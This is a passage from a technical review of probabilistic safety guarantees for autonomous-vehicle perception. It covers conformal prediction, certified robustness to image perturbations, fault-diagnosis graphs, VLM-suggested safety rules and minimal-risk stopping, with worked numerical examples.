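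Geng and colleagues treat each drive as a single case and divide the car's possible states into regions. They record the largest perception error in each region on each drive, then apply the conformal rule to each region's maxima. If region i has a permitted risk of αᵢ, the chance that any region's limit fails during a drive is at most the sum of the αᵢ. If the error stays below 1 metre on straights but reaches 5 metres in bends, the car needs the 5-metre limit only in bends.

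Reachability analysis uses these limits to calculate every state that the car could reach. If none of these states is dangerous, the drive is safe with at least the chosen probability. Smaller error limits give a smaller set of reachable states, which makes it easier to show that the set contains no dangerous ones. A search program chooses the boundaries between the regions, giving priority to states that the car visits often or early in the drive, because early uncertainty grows with every step.

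The main published figures are from Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A neural network estimates the car's position from images. The group calibrated the limits for 95% coverage and tested them on 2,000 further runs. "Total width" in the table is the sum of the widths of the reachable sets over the run, so lower is better.

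| Error limits | Total width | Coverage in test | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By time step, best result | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |

Seven regions gave a total width 21% smaller than the best result with limits by time step. Two regions gave a much worse result, probably because the limit for a wide region still has to cover its worst part. Adding regions takes more computing time, because a reachable set that crosses a boundary splits into branches.

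In the second test, a neural network used lidar to guide a one-tenth-scale racing car. The perception error depended on several state variables at once, so the group used two-dimensional regions. Geng and colleagues again report significantly smaller reachable sets than with limits set for each time step.

Neither result shows that the limits would hold in new conditions. The Mountain Car test used blurred images, which the group describes as a distribution shift because the network had learned from unblurred ones. But the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs, so the limits already allowed for it. If the blur had appeared only after calibration, the 95% guarantee would not have applied. The runs also came from a single controller, and a different one would visit the regions differently.

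Regions help only with the differences that engineers use to define them. For example, separate limits for straights and bends still average over fog and clear weather, unless the regions are also divided by weather.

### Putting rules inside the prediction set

For road signs, the prediction is a set of labels instead of a range. A planner given a set such as {50, 80} can obey the lower limit until the sign becomes clearer. The set should contain the true sign with the guaranteed probability and have as few other labels as possible.

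An attack on the images breaks the guarantee, because altered images are not exchangeable with the unaltered calibration images. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with weighted rules that connect a main sign classifier to smaller feature networks, as in KEMLP.

COLEP applies the rules with probabilistic circuits, which are graphs of additions and multiplications that calculate exact probabilities in one pass. Suppose an attacked speed-limit sign gets a score of 0.9 for "stop sign", but the octagon network gives it 0. If the rule "a stop sign is an octagon" has weight w, every combination that obeys it gains a factor of eʷ. The corrected probability of a stop sign is then

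0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × eʷ)

With the weight of 1.5 that Kang and colleagues use in their experiments, this is still 67%. A weight of 3 would lower it to 31%. A single rule therefore has only a moderate effect at the published weight, but COLEP combines 28 rules in three circuits, for shape, border colour and content. The circuits increase the time needed to process a road sign only from 13.2 to 13.5 milliseconds.

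The guarantee covers changes to an image up to a chosen size. Randomised smoothing, which the certified pipelines of Yang and colleagues also use, limits how much such a change can alter each network's score. A formula uses these limits to calculate limits on the circuits' outputs. COLEP then calibrates with the worst score that an attack within this size could give each calibration image, so the threshold allows for the attack. If the new image comes from the same conditions as the calibration images and the attacker stays within the size limit, the prediction set contains the true sign with at least the chosen probability.

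The table compares COLEP with RSCP, an earlier robust method that doesn't use rules. The required coverage was 90%, and the attack size was 0.25.

| Images | RSCP coverage | RSCP labels per set | COLEP coverage | COLEP labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 German road signs | 96.8% | 2.36 | 97.0% | 2.13 |
| 10 animals and vehicles | 91.0% | 3.56 | 92.3% | 2.55 |
| 50 animals | 92.3% | 5.98 | 95.2% | 4.57 |

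The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell below 90% in a similar test. The rules made the road-sign sets only about 10% smaller, and most sets still contained more than one sign, leaving the planner to choose between them. The attacks were even smaller than the image changes that CARE certified for road signs, so the guarantee would not cover a sticker or a patch of snow.

The rules in this method are applied before calibration, so calibration measures the errors of the whole pipeline, including any that the rules cause. A false rule therefore enlarges the sets but does not lower the coverage, as long as the conditions stay the same. The paper's example of a rule, "speed limit signs are square", is false for the German signs in its images, on which speed limits are round.

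### Logically consistent sets

Applying rules after calibration can lower coverage. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) present COCOCO in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*. The method builds one conformal set for the concepts in a scene and another for the decision that follows from them. It then removes every member of one set that no member of the other supports. They prove that a single round of removals is enough.

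Suppose a car may go only if the light is green and the crossing is empty, and must otherwise stop. The concept set contains "green, empty", "green, occupied" and "red, empty", and the decision set contains only "stop". COCOCO removes "green, empty" because it would lead to "go". If the decision set instead contained only "go" and the concept set only "red, empty", COCOCO would empty both sets. This is a useful warning because it can happen only if one of the sets left out the true value or the rule is wrong. Repairing the output until it obeys the rules, as in the ROAD-R tests, would hide the conflict.

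The true answer survives only if neither set has missed it. If the concept set misses with probability at most β and the decision set with probability at most α, the guaranteed coverage after the removals is

1 − α − β

or 80% when each set starts at 90%. Here it helps if the two sets fail on the same images, because the failures then overlap. If they always failed together, coverage would stay at 90%. This is the opposite of what redundant sensors need.

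The 80% guarantee also depends on complete and correct rules. In one test, the rules could not separate dogs from horses or cars from lorries, and they gave the correct label from correct concepts only 80% of the time. The guarantee then falls to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 62%. The measured coverage was 89%, well above the guarantee.

In a test on chest X-rays, COCOCO left an average of 2.9 possible symptom combinations, compared with 5.3 for an earlier method that corrects only the decision set. However, the true combination was included less often, in 83% of cases instead of 91%. The four main tests used X-rays, restaurant reviews, photographs of animals and vehicles, and handwritten digits. None used driving scenes, which may involve many more concepts, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of concepts.

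### How much coverage a shift can remove

All these conformal guarantees assume the new cases resemble the calibration cases, apart from the small changes COLEP allows. The total variation distance d measures how much two sets of conditions differ, and equals the largest difference in any one event's probability between them. It ranges from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for conditions with nothing in common.

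The loss of coverage follows directly from this definition. One of the possible events is "the true value lies outside the predicted set". Its probability can't differ between the two conditions by more than d, so

miss rate in new conditions ≤ miss rate in calibration + d

Suppose engineers have validated a miss rate of 0.1%, and the car then moves to a region with d = 5%. The guaranteed limit on the miss rate rises to 5.1%, which is 51 times as high. Validating a lower miss rate barely helps, because even 0.001% would give a limit of 5.001%.

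A simple case nearly reaches this limit. Suppose the calibration data contain no snow, snow covers the road in 5% of the new cases, and the network fails in every snowy case. The miss rate is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or just under 5.1%. If the network works well in snow, the true rate may stay near 0.1%, but we cannot tell this from the calibration data.

The distance d also depends on whether a case is a road section or a whole drive. If 5% of road sections in the new region have a condition that the calibration data lack, and a drive crosses 20 independent sections, 64% of drives encounter that condition. For a limit that covers whole drives, like that of Geng and colleagues, d is therefore 64%, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

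COLEP still guarantees its coverage when an attacker changes every image very slightly. Such an attack can bring d close to 1, where the formula above gives no useful limit. Snow in 5% of images gives a d of only 5%, but COLEP's guarantee doesn't cover it because snow changes those images far more than COLEP allows.

Engineers rarely know d. It is very hard to estimate for whole camera images, because two cities differ in many details that don't affect the error. Comparing the errors themselves is easier, and the formula still holds if d is the distance between the two error distributions. But measuring those errors requires true distances or labels from the new region, and engineers who have enough of those can recalibrate there instead.

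### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the new region has the same kinds of conditions in different proportions, a weighted correction can do much better than adding d. Each calibration case gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_cal(x)

where x describes the conditions, and the two terms are how probable these conditions are in the new region and in the calibration data. This fraction is called a density ratio. The conformal rule then uses the weighted errors, with an allowance for the weight of the new case itself.

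Suppose there are 1,000 calibration cases, 900 in dry weather and 100 in rain. The distance error exceeds 3 metres in 18 of the dry cases and 30 of the rainy ones, or 4.8% of the total. In the new region it rains half the time, so each dry case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each rainy case gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted share of errors above 3 metres is

(18 × 0.56 + 30 × 5) / (900 × 0.56 + 100 × 5) ≈ 16%

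A 3-metre limit is therefore too small for 95% coverage in the new region, and the weighted rule will give a larger one. Adding the total variation distance of 40% would have given a limit of 44.8% on the miss rate, which is valid but almost useless.

Even when the weights are right, the correction makes the result less certain. Most of the total now depends on 100 rainy cases, so the result is about as uncertain as one from 360 equally weighted cases. The correction also can't cover conditions that are absent from the calibration data. With no snow in the data, p_cal is zero for snow, and there is no case whose weight could be raised.

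Engineers usually have to estimate the density ratio too. For a single yes-or-no condition such as rain, they can count cases. For more complicated descriptions, they commonly train a classifier to tell calibration cases from new ones and convert its scores into ratios. The guarantee then depends on another learned model. If that model estimates the share of rain at 20% when it is really 50%, the weighted calculation gives 7.6% for errors above 3 metres instead of 16%. The 30-point difference in the share of rain is again a total variation distance, so a strict guarantee would have to add it to the 7.6%.

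Describing the conditions in more detail does not solve this problem. A classifier given whole images might use the new city's buildings to separate the two sets perfectly. All the calibration cases would then get weights near zero, even though the buildings may not affect the distance error. A short description, such as rain and distance, avoids this but assumes that nothing else affects the error. If the new city's streets are darker when it rains, the error rate in rain will differ from that in the calibration data, and even correct weights will give the wrong limit.

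### Testing whether a verified model fits a new place

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, use labelled data from the new environment to check whether an existing safety proof still applies. Their method first divides the car's states and the perception outputs into bins. It then uses data to estimate how often each output occurs for each true state, with a confidence interval for each estimate. These intervals form an interval Markov decision process, a model in which the exact probability of moving between states is unknown but lies within stated limits.

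A standard verification program then finds the worst combination of probabilities within the intervals and calculates how likely the car is to remain safe in that case. If the result is at least 1 − β, the car will remain safe with at least that probability in every environment whose probabilities all lie within the intervals.

To check whether the model fits a new environment, the researchers start by treating all possible output probabilities as equally plausible, then use Bayes' rule to update them with the new data. The confidence that the model fits is the share of the posterior that lies inside the old intervals.

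Suppose the old interval for "distance error below 1 metre" in one state runs from 90% to 96%, and the only other outcome is a larger error. The table shows the confidence for several samples from a new environment.

| New data | Confidence that the interval fits |
|---|---|
| No images | 6% |
| 5 images, all below 1 metre | 25% |
| 100 images, 93 below 1 metre | 75% |
| 100 images, 70 below 1 metre | Almost 0% |
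| 100 images, 99 below 1 metre | 8% |

With few images, the confidence is low even if perception works perfectly, which is sensible. A drawback is that the method counts any departure from the interval as a poor fit, even when perception is better in the new environment than in the old one, as in the last row.

The final guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the car is safe with probability at least 1 − β. If the confidence is 95% and the verified safety is 99.9%, the overall probability of a safe drive is at least 0.95 × 0.999, or about 94.9%. The chance of failure could again be as high as about 5.1%, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the environment.

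Peper and colleagues combine the confidence values for many states into one. The cautious option is to take the lowest value, but a state with few new images can make it very low, so they use the median in practice. In their tests on Mountain Car and a synthetic task in which a vehicle follows waypoints, the median separated familiar from unfamiliar environments well. But the median can be 99% while the model fits badly in almost half of the states. The safety proof does not apply in those states, which could include safety-critical ones such as the approach to a crossing.

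Strictly speaking, even the lowest value is not cautious enough, because the proof requires the model to fit in every state at once. If the model fits in each of 100 states with 99% confidence and the estimates are independent, the confidence that it fits in all of them is about 37%.

The method also requires recording the true states in the new environment before the car relies on the proof there. This is feasible for a planned launch in another city. But the check takes place before deployment, so it cannot detect later changes, such as a slipped camera or the first snow.

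## Detecting failed sensors and failed context while driving

A camera can slip on its mount after the last safety check, and roadworks can make a map wrong overnight. While driving, a car can look for such failures by comparing its components with each other, since it has no correct answers to check its perception against. If the radar detects a stationary object 40 metres ahead and the camera does not, at least one of them is wrong, but it is harder to find out which.

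### Diagnostic graphs

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) organises such comparisons in a diagnostic graph. The graph covers the modules of a perception system, such as a camera detector, and their outputs, such as the detector's list of objects. Each module and output has one or more failure modes, for example "missed or invented an object", and each failure mode is a yes-or-no variable.

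Two kinds of relation link these variables. The first is a consistency test, which compares outputs and returns "pass" or "fail". The second encodes what engineers know beforehand, such as that a wrong output implies a fault in the module that produced it. The software receives only the test results and has to infer the faults, which it can do in three ways.

The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of faults that could explain the test results. The probabilistic method turns the graph into a factor graph, with a prior for each fault and two numbers for each test and fault: the chance d that the fault triggers the test, and the chance a of a false alarm when the fault is absent. The probability that a test passes is then

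P(pass) = product of (1 − dᵢ) over the faults present × product of (1 − aᵢ) over the faults absent

and the software searches for the most probable combination of faults. The third method trains a graph neural network, which exchanges learned messages along the links, to predict the faults from labelled examples.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar module each report whether a pedestrian is ahead, and a test compares each pair.

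| Faulty modules | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Radar | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Lidar and radar | Fail | Fail | Pass |

If at most one module is faulty, the results identify it. But suppose a pedestrian is standing close to a metal barrier, and the lidar and radar software both treat her as part of it. Only the camera detects her. The results are the same as for a faulty camera, so the deterministic method wrongly identifies the camera as the faulty module.

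The result of the probabilistic method depends on the assumed priors. If only the camera detects a pedestrian, and each module is wrong in 1% of cases independently of the others, the probability that the camera is at fault is 99%. If half of the lidar's errors coincide with radar errors, that probability falls to 67% for the same test results, leaving a one-in-three chance that the pedestrian is real. If all three modules miss a pedestrian, every test passes and the error goes undetected.

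### How many faults the tests can identify

A diagnostic graph is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify the faults correctly when there are at most κ of them. For N failure modes, the theorem that Antonante and colleagues use requires that

- κ is at most (N − 1)/2,
- every failure mode takes part in at least κ tests, and
- the tests connect every sufficiently large group of failure modes to enough others outside it.

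The theorem assumes that each test compares two failure modes. The test must always fail if exactly one is present and always pass if neither is. If both are present, it may pass or fail. Three modules can therefore tolerate at most one fault, and adding a fourth does not raise this limit.

Extra modules help only if there are enough tests. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) describes five modules in a ring, each testing the next. The first condition would allow two faults among five modules, but the ring tolerates only one. If modules 1 and 2 are both faulty, module 1 may wrongly pass module 2, and module 2 may pass module 3. The results then look as if only module 1 had failed.

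Real tests sometimes miss faults and raise false alarms, so the 2022 paper adds a probabilistic guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected mistakes ≤ average mistakes in the data + N × √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of labelled samples. A mistake is a missed fault or a false alarm. This bound holds for any of the three methods, but the samples must be independent and come from the same conditions as the driving to which the bound applies. Like a coverage guarantee, it limits only an average.

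### Tests in a driving simulator

Antonante and colleagues tested the methods on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They simulated ten scenarios, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, in different light and weather. Every 0.3 seconds, 18 tests compared the outputs of the camera, lidar and radar detectors and of the module that merges them. The tests checked for missed or falsely detected objects, position errors above 2.5 metres and misclassified objects.

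The simpler of the two baselines treats both outputs as faulty whenever a test fails. The other uses a fixed reliability ranking, with the radar highest and the camera lowest, and treats the lower-ranked output as faulty. The table shows how often each method was right about individual failure modes.

| Method | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| Best neural network overall | 96.5% | 82.0% |
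| Deterministic | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| Baseline with ranking | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Simple baseline | 89.1% | 72.1% |

The factor graph was best at identifying faulty outputs, but the fixed ranking was better at identifying faulty modules. The output scores are less impressive than they look because faults were rare. The published precision of 85.2% and recall of 67.1% correspond to 98 of 146 faults found, with 17 false alarms, among 1,980 labels. A monitor that never reported a fault would have been 92.6% accurate. The simple baseline was slightly more accurate at detecting whether any output was wrong than the factor graph, which can treat a failed test as a false alarm.

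The deterministic guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. If comparisons can miss errors only when they match, the method can identify up to three active failure modes in the Apollo graph. But a detector that misses an object counts as two failures, one for its output and one for its module, so two detectors that miss the same pedestrian exceed this limit. If tests can also miss single faults, as the deterministic method assumed in the experiments, the limit is zero.

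With 16 failure modes and 165 test samples, the probabilistic guarantee adds an allowance of about 1.7 mistakes per sample, at 95% confidence, to the 1.1 that the factor graph made on average. The paper reports bounds below one mistake for most methods, counting outputs and modules separately. A bound that low for the outputs would require more than 165 samples. The whole dataset has only 1,650 samples, or about eight minutes of driving, and samples taken 0.3 seconds apart are not independent.

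In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in varied light and weather, the average warning time was 7.5 seconds and there were no false alarms. However, the deer was outside the radar's field of view for a few metres while the camera and lidar both missed it, so no test failed and the alarm stopped while the deer was still there.

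### When the test or the map is at fault

A consistency test can itself be a learned model, such as a network that detects out-of-distribution images. Suppose such a test catches 90% of faults under its training conditions and gives false alarms in 5% of faultless cases. If the prior probability of a fault is 10%, a pass lowers it to 1.2%. If the test catches only 40% of faults in fog, the probability of a fault after a pass is 6.6%, but the factor graph still computes 1.2%.

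Some checks do not need a learned model. Possenti and colleagues suggest checking timestamps and frame sequences to detect software faults, which often produce missing, stale or empty images. They recommend comparing sensors with each other to detect misalignment, and using a separate health indicator for each sensor to detect dirt or hardware damage. They also provide 94 routines that add artificial faults to recorded data, so engineers can measure how often and how quickly a monitor detects each kind of fault.

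A stored map can be one of the modules in a diagnostic graph. In the localisation system from the 2020 paper, one module estimates the car's absolute position by satellite and another by matching lidar scans to a map. Three others estimate only how the car has moved. If the two absolute positions differ, comparing them does not show which is wrong. The movement estimates help identify the wrong one if it suddenly jumps. But if the whole map is shifted by two metres, the position based on it still moves exactly as the car does, so comparing it with the movement estimates does not reveal the error.

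The car can sometimes act to resolve the ambiguity. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts what the perception system would output under each possible fault, then uses control inputs to make the faults easier to tell apart. For example, a small change of speed or direction might distinguish two explanations that fit equally well while the car drives straight. In traffic, there may not be room for such a manoeuvre.

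### Safety rules from a vision-language model

Hand-written rules cover only the situations engineers foresaw. A vision-language model (VLM), a neural network trained on images and text, can suggest rules for an unfamiliar scene. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM this way in CORE, a framework for mobile robots. CORE was tested in buildings and on pavements, not on road vehicles.

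The VLM receives a camera image and general instructions that don't name objects. It returns short rules made from four operators: ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN. For a hospital corridor, it might mark ON(floor) as safe and AROUND(wet floor sign) as unsafe. For a row of traffic cones, it can mark the gaps as unsafe with BETWEEN(cones), even though the robot would fit through them.

A second network finds the named objects in the image. The software widens the outline of an object for AROUND and fills the space between objects for BETWEEN. It then uses depth measurements to map these areas onto a floor grid with 20-centimetre cells. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the points observed in it so far were in safe areas. Several images in which the VLM missed a hazard can therefore outweigh the first image in which it recognised the hazard.

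Finally, a control barrier function keeps the robot inside the safe area. If h is the distance to the edge of this area, the robot's command must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −0.25 × h

with h in metres and time in seconds. One metre from the edge, the robot may approach it at up to 0.25 m/s, and at the edge it has to stop. The software chooses the permitted command closest to the planned one.

### A bound for missed hazards

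The barrier protects the robot only from hazards that the VLM has recognised. The probability bound therefore uses a cautious estimate of the chance that one new observation reveals a hazard. In a test on 100 images, the VLM chose the right unsafe areas 85% of the time, and Ravichandran and colleagues lower this to 75% to allow for the small sample. The robot moves at up to 0.35 m/s and takes about three seconds per observation, so it gets three observations while it travels four metres. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a hazard all three times is 0.25³, or about 1.6%.

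The proof must cover a whole journey, so it tracks the quantity c/(r + ℓ), where r is the distance to the nearest undetected hazard and c and ℓ are positive constants. This quantity reaches its maximum, c/ℓ, when the robot enters the hazard. If the robot observes often enough to keep the expected value at or below a tenth of the maximum, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching the maximum to a tenth, which guarantees that at least 90% of journeys avoid undetected hazards.

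The theorem also allows for a share γ of worst-case environments in which the VLM cannot recognise the hazards reliably. The robot may have no protection there, so γ counts fully towards the permitted risk. If the total permitted risk is 10% and γ is 3%, the bound for all other environments has to be 7%. According to the main text, a third of the permitted risk goes to the worst-case environments, but the calculation in the appendix sets γ to zero and assumes that the 75% detection rate holds everywhere.

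If the VLM fails completely in a quarter of environments and works perfectly in the rest, the guarantee falls from 90% to 75%, according to the appendix. More observations would not help in that quarter. In one simulated run, the VLM listed a bin and a table but left out a wet floor sign visible in the same image. The next image of the sign would have looked much the same, so the VLM could have missed it again.

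The simulation used a warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area. The planned route led to a hazard, such as a working forklift, in 30 of the 60 runs and was harmless in the rest.

| Method | Harmless runs completed | Unsafe runs prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules written in advance without seeing the scene | 93.3% | 16.6% |
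| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |
| CORE on a real four-legged robot | 86.6% | 86.6% |

Looking at the scene made a large difference compared with using rules written in advance. But the 93.3% figure represents 28 of 30 unsafe runs, so the true failure rate could still be about 20%, and the result does not confirm the 90% guarantee. The real robot was below 90%, mainly because the software misplaced hazards or did not find them in the image.

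CORE is also far too slow for a car. The VLM took 4.4 seconds per image in the experiments, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 61 metres in that time. Ravichandran and colleagues write that high-speed driving would need a more detailed model of motion and more complex control.

### Can these models recognise unfamiliar road scenes?

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tested a VLM on familiar objects in unusual places, such as a stop sign on a billboard or a fire hose across the road. The VLM first used the early part of a video to decide what the car should do, then compared this with what the car did. It judged 83.0% of 235 computer-generated clips correctly, compared with 74.5% when it assessed each whole video in one step.

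In a variant of the test, the method caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which it ignored a real hazard. The main version also gave false alarms on 12% of the normal clips. If one scene in 1,000 requires intervention, an alarm would raise the probability that intervention is needed from 0.1% to only about 0.6%. In the variant, the median processing time was 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, so the method is currently fast enough to review recordings but not to trigger braking.

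Faster monitors need smaller models or simpler tasks. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes running a VLM once or twice a second alongside the normal driving software and switching to a fail-safe system when the VLM is confident that something is wrong. Hazards may be hard to detect in time, though. According to *Vision and Language* (2026), many hazards in one collection of dashcam videos are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels when a driver begins to react.

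Training on dangerous scenes seems to help models respond to hazards. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) tested a VLM trained for driver alerts on 2,211 simulated crashes filmed from the roadside rather than from a dashcam. The model gave an alert in 88.9% of them, while a general-purpose model without this training rarely did. Every clip contained a crash, so the test could not measure false alarms. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested six models that drive the car themselves and found that they reacted weakly or barely at all to objects in their path. Brief training on edited scenes made one of them react much better, even to objects absent from that training.

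Other hazards depend on how people relate to each other. *SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) simulates scenes such as a child running away from a parent, and reports that 11 existing anomaly detectors had difficulty with them. It also cites an earlier study in which VLMs often answered driving questions about as well without the image as with it. Answers that don't depend on the image are priors about what is usual on roads. They may be mistaken for observations, and they are least useful when the scene is unusual.

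### Choosing a response

Not every conflict matters, because an error such as misplacing a car on the far side of a divided road may not affect the planned route. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses a detected fault to construct an alternative version of the scene, then calculates how much riskier the planned route would be if that version were true. On recorded driving data, the method's F1 score for deciding when to trigger a safety manoeuvre was twice that of the best baseline.

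If the conflict does matter, the mildest response is to trust the context label less. In the earlier motorway example, the prior for a pedestrian was about 0.01% when 1% of the "motorway" labels were wrong. If a conflict with another source raises the probability of a wrong label to 30%, the prior rises to about 0.3%. The car keeps some benefit from the label but will brake for more false detections. This response also requires a good estimate of the probability that the label is wrong.

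Dropping the suspect source is simpler. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), the software discards the output of a perception model that disagrees too much with the others and merges the rest. It can also switch to a separate path that detects objects from their geometry without AI. But the discarded source may be the correct one, like the camera in the three-module example.

Dropping a context cue can also make the car less cautious. If the map shows a busy crossing with a prior of 20%, and the detector with the likelihood ratio of 19 finds nobody, the posterior is 1.3%. If the car discards the map and uses a general prior of 1%, the posterior is 0.05%. The planner with the 1,000-fold weighting would slow down in the first case and drive on in the second. Dropping a disputed cue only when the cue makes the car less cautious would be safer, although this would cause more needless stops.

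Slowing down gives the sensors time for more observations. It also shortens the stopping distance, from 23 metres at 50 km/h to 10 metres at 30 km/h, assuming a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s². The lower speed adds 48 seconds to each kilometre, which may be acceptable in a town if conflicts are rare. On a motorway, a much slower car is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

Stopping is the usual last resort. Engineers call the intended end state a minimal risk condition, and *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that this concept is based on the assumption that less motion means less risk. That assumption can be wrong on a fast road. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe and that the hard shoulder usually involves the least risk. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 163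 metres to stop. If a bend or a lorry hides the stationary car until the driver is closer than that, braking alone will not prevent a collision.

A car can also stop in the path of an ambulance, on a railway crossing or in a tunnel. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) therefore argues that a manoeuvre performed without analysing the surroundings cannot count as a minimal risk manoeuvre. But a car that stops because its perception has failed may be unable to analyse its surroundings. To reach the hard shoulder, it must still detect the lane edge and the vehicles beside it, using at least one part of the system that the fault has not affected.
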